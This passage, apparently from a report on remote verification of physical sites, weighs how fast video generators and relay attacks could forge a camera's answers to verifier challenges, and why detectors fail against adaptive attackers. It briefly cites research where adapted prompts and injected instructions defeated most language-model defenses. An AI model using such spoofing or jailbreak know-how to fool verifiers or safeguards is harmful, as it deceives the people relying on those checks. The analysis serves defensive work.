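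A much faster system appeared in October. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports generating video of 864 by 480 pixels at 60 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, with 112 milliseconds between a key press and the first frame that reflects it. The paper lists delays for four similar systems, ranging from 517 milliseconds, on eight data-center processors, to 10.2 seconds. These figures are only roughly comparable because the paper estimates some of them from the time each system takes to generate a chunk of video.

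Matrix-Game 4.0 uses an ordinary game engine, rather than its video model, to keep track of every object in the scene. The engine draws a crude version of each frame out of blocks, and the video model adds materials, light and detail. According to Zhang and colleagues, scenes kept their appearance throughout 40-second test runs, though they support this with sample frames rather than a measurement. Those runs used two refinement steps per chunk, while the 112-millisecond delay comes from a version with one. The second step improves the picture but lowers the maximum rate from 83 to 57 frames a second. The team also had to train a separate model for each game.

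Other systems generate video of people. *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026) describes a model that holds live conversations with sound and 640 by 368 pixel video at 25 frames a second. It responds in about 200 milliseconds, or about 550 including an assumed network delay.

Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced in October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026), generates interactive worlds with sound in real time. It became available to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). The Chinese news site ifeng, citing The Verge, reports that a scene stays coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in a trial version of its predecessor (*Google's World Model Genie 4 Seems Strong, but Can It Only Last Two Minutes?*, 2026). Viewers noticed errors in Google's own demonstrations, including a square castle tower that became round and a motorcyclist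 who acquired a helmet during the ride (Popular AI, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, 2026). Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift.

A generator has to divide its computing power between speed and consistency. *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) explains that a short memory of earlier frames helps a model respond quickly, but the model must retrieve older frames to stay consistent over long periods. *Fewer, Better Frames* (2026) argues that generating 30 to 60 frames a second is of little use if paths vanish and tree trunks change shape from one frame to the next.

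A generated world may also run at the wrong speed. *RAR* (2026) gives the relative speed as

ρ = r/f,

where r is the number of updates the computer produces per second and f is the number of updates that represent one second in the generated world. If r is 20 and f is 24, ρ is 0.83, and a pump that really takes 10 seconds to stop would take 12 in the video. A Verifier who knows the pump could notice that.

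A request to turn the camera beside the valve would be harder for a generator to meet than a request to change the width of its image, but generators already handle camera movement well. *Did You Steal My Shot?* (Zhang and Ping, 2026) reports that video generators can imitate complicated camera moves from simple prompts, although not necessarily in real time. The live models that Duan and colleagues tested respond to requests to turn, tilt or move sideways. Such a model will show something plausible to the left of the valve, but whether it shows what is really there depends on what information the attacker has given it about the room.

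### Which deadlines are short enough

None of these papers tested a generator against a physical challenge, so what follows is an inference from comparing Matrix-Game 4.0's 112 milliseconds with the time scales of the challenges described earlier.

| Challenge | Time scale | A delay of 112 ms is |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action in front of a camera | About 3 seconds | Short enough |
| Eye reflexes over several rounds (simulated) | Extra delay of 50 ms | About twice too long |
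| Response in the next frame, at 30 frames a second | 33 ms | More than 3 times too long |
| Colored band reflected from a face | 2 ms | More than 50 times too long |
| Random silence of a magnetic wheel sensor | 100 to 200 µs | At least 560 times too long |
| Timed bits in distance bounding | About 100 ns | About a million times too long |

When the challenge is a task for a person to carry out, a generator has ample time to produce the answer. The live face swaps in Brno were already fast enough to complete such tests, and were detected mainly through errors in the picture.

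The fastest generator still lags live video by a few frames. The Verifier can detect this lag only if it knows, to within a few hundredths of a second, when the challenge reached the scene and when the camera recorded the response. Face Flashing achieves this precision by using a screen and a camera in the same device. If the Verifier instead sends a request over the internet and waits for video, a constant extra delay of 112 milliseconds looks much like a slower connection.

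For the shortest time scales in the table, the speed of video generators hardly matters, because a simpler device may still meet a deadline that a video generator can't. An attacker facing PyCRA, for example, only has to stop transmitting, which the sampling race attack did in less than 5 microseconds.

### Why detectors do worse against adaptive attackers

If a generator can forge the answer before the deadline, the Verifier has to recognize the forgery by its flaws. Developers usually test a detector on forgeries that somebody made without knowing about the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on protecting image classifiers, calls instead for adaptive attacks, which the tester constructs after the defense is complete.

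The same paper recommends trying many attacks and counting the most successful one for each test case. For example, suppose two attacks each fool a detector on a different 50 of 100 videos. Each attack alone gives a false acceptance rate of 50%, but an attacker who knows which to use for each video succeeds every time.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, observes that many academic evaluations still use attacks that don't adapt to the defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) circumvented 13 defenses even though their developers had attempted adaptive tests. In one case, the developers' adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defense. Knowing the defense should help an attacker considerably, so such a result suggests that the test attack was weak.

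The most extensive recent evidence comes from language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defenses against prompts that elicit harmful information and against malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. In their original evaluations, most of these defenses stopped almost every attack. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

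These figures don't apply directly to cameras and valves. Nasr and colleagues deliberately used considerable resources in their attacks, whereas a Verifier may allow only a few attempts and change the challenge each time. The closest physical evidence is the robot-arm experiment, where three of the checks caught most of the unrefined simulator output but few of the refined forgeries.

A fresh challenge makes it harder for an attacker to adapt forgeries to a detector. Suppose 1% of forgeries pass the detector and the attacker has a copy of it. With time to produce 100 independent forgeries and test them privately, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. If the deadline leaves time for only ten, the chance is about 10%. But a fresh challenge doesn't stop an attacker who has improved the generator beforehand so that most of its output passes.

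Detectors can also fail because an attacker uses a newer generator, even if the attacker knows nothing about the detector. In their survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) call performance across generators the field's "central open challenge". Each type of generator may leave its own statistical traces, and a detector trained on one type's traces can miss forgeries that lack them. Compression by video platforms also alters the traces.

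The detector in Brno did well against unfamiliar face-swap tools, but existing detectors did poorly on altered surveillance pictures. A good score on unfamiliar face swaps is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch forged pictures of a pump room.

### Reasons to expect a lasting advantage

The speed of light limits how quickly an attacker can receive and answer a challenge. How much this helps depends on how precisely the Verifier can time the response. Relaying a challenge to another valve 1,000 kilometers away adds at least 6.7 milliseconds to the round trip, or about 10 in optical fiber, which is less than the duration of one video frame. To exclude a second valve 100 meters away, the Verifier would have to detect an extra 0.7 microseconds, which requires trusted equipment near the valve.

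The attacker's equipment also needs time to react, but the sampling race showed that this delay can be too short to measure. A Verifier can rely on the delay when the attacker uses powerful coils, but not when the attacker can buy faster electronics.

The mirror room weakens the argument that some objects are too complicated to simulate, because the trained network was approaching an acceptable answer without solving the physics. Complexity protects an object best when the attacker can't collect many of its responses, as with the glass vials for neutron inspections.

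Finally, a Verifier can demand several kinds of evidence that have to agree. Shen and colleagues thought that forging matching live feeds from several cameras would be impractical. That may not last, because Matrix-Game 4.0's engine maintains a single world from which it could in principle draw many views, though Zhang and colleagues still list consistent views for several players as future work. Agreement between picture and sound is already weaker evidence than it was, since ifeng reports that Genie 4 generates both with one model. Additional sensors help most if the Prover doesn't control them.

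### Reasons to expect the advantage to shrink

Generators are improving quickly. Zhang and colleagues cut their system's delay from 1,110 to 112 milliseconds on the same graphics card by changing the model and its software. Before Genie 4's release, Google's Jack Parker-Holder discussed how far the previous version was from the real world in the heise online interview *Like 2021 with LLMs*. That version could not generate moving people or ambient sound, and Genie 4 can generate both. Running a generator on a local graphics card also avoids sending data to and from a distant data center, which Parker-Holder described as part of the technical difficulty.

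At this rate of progress, generators would soon meet a deadline of one video frame, but meeting a deadline of 2 milliseconds would take much longer. Matrix-Game 4.0 takes 48 milliseconds just to refine one chunk of four frames. Its total delay would have to fall by another factor of more than 50, and these papers don't indicate when or whether that will happen.

Attackers can also learn to simulate a particular site. For a simple machine, this may take very little data, as the learning-based attacks on watermarked plants showed. A detailed room is much harder to simulate. Zhang and colleagues trained on between 290 and 643 hours of video per game, and their game engine supplied every scene in both a simplified and a detailed version that matched pixel by pixel. A real pump room has no matching simplified version, but the company that owns the room could film it for as long as it liked and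 would know in advance which valve the Verifier would ask about.

A relay avoids these problems because it doesn't generate anything. Live video of a closed valve elsewhere contains correct shadows, reflections and sounds, and a worker there can carry out the Verifier's requests. This threat exists now and doesn't depend on progress in AI. However, the attacker needs a second valve that resembles the first closely enough. Coded lamps or an object that nobody can copy would distinguish the two places, provided the Prover can't move them to the other valve.

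Verifiers may also weaken their own checks to avoid rejecting honest users. If everyone could take the Brno test twice and the attempts were independent, the share of genuine users rejected would fall from 11.1% to 1.2%, but the share of attackers accepted would rise from 2.8% to 5.5%. An attacker who passes half the time would pass 75% of the time with a second try. The pressure to weaken checks is greater with bank customers than with a fixed camera beside a valve, because the Verifier can measure how that camera normally behaves and set a narrow tolerance for it, although the network connection may still be unreliable.

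### Limits from physics and limits from cost

Some obstacles to an attacker will remain no matter how good generators become, while others depend on what equipment and models can do today. This table's judgments about the future are inferences from the evidence above.

| Obstacle for the attacker | Reason | How long a Verifier can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| An old recording can't react to a later random choice | Causality | Indefinitely, if the choice is unpredictable |
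| A distant device can't answer sooner than light allows | Physics | Indefinitely, with a trusted clock and a key nobody has copied |
| Measuring a photon at the wrong setting destroys its information | Physics | Indefinitely, but the proof needs a quantum memory |
| A strong magnetic coil can't stop instantly | Physics and engineering | Probably for years, if the sensor takes readings often enough |
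| Video generators respond in about 100 ms | Current models and hardware | Not for years |
| Generated scenes drift and contain visible errors | Current models | Not for years |
| The mirror room's responses take weeks to learn | Number of mirrors and measuring speed | Until the attacker has enough data |

Checks based on physical limits also depend on practical conditions. For example, the light-speed limit on a camera's distance is permanent, but the chip that stores the camera's key may not stay secure.

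Limits based on the resources a generator needs can still be useful if the Verifier replaces the check before those limits expire. In the mirror room, the Verifier would have to return to rearrange the mirrors and record a new list well before the estimated eight weeks are up, which may be too expensive for a store of warheads. Checks that look for errors in generated media, such as D-CAPTCHA, are harder to replace on time because their developers don't know when a better generator will appear.
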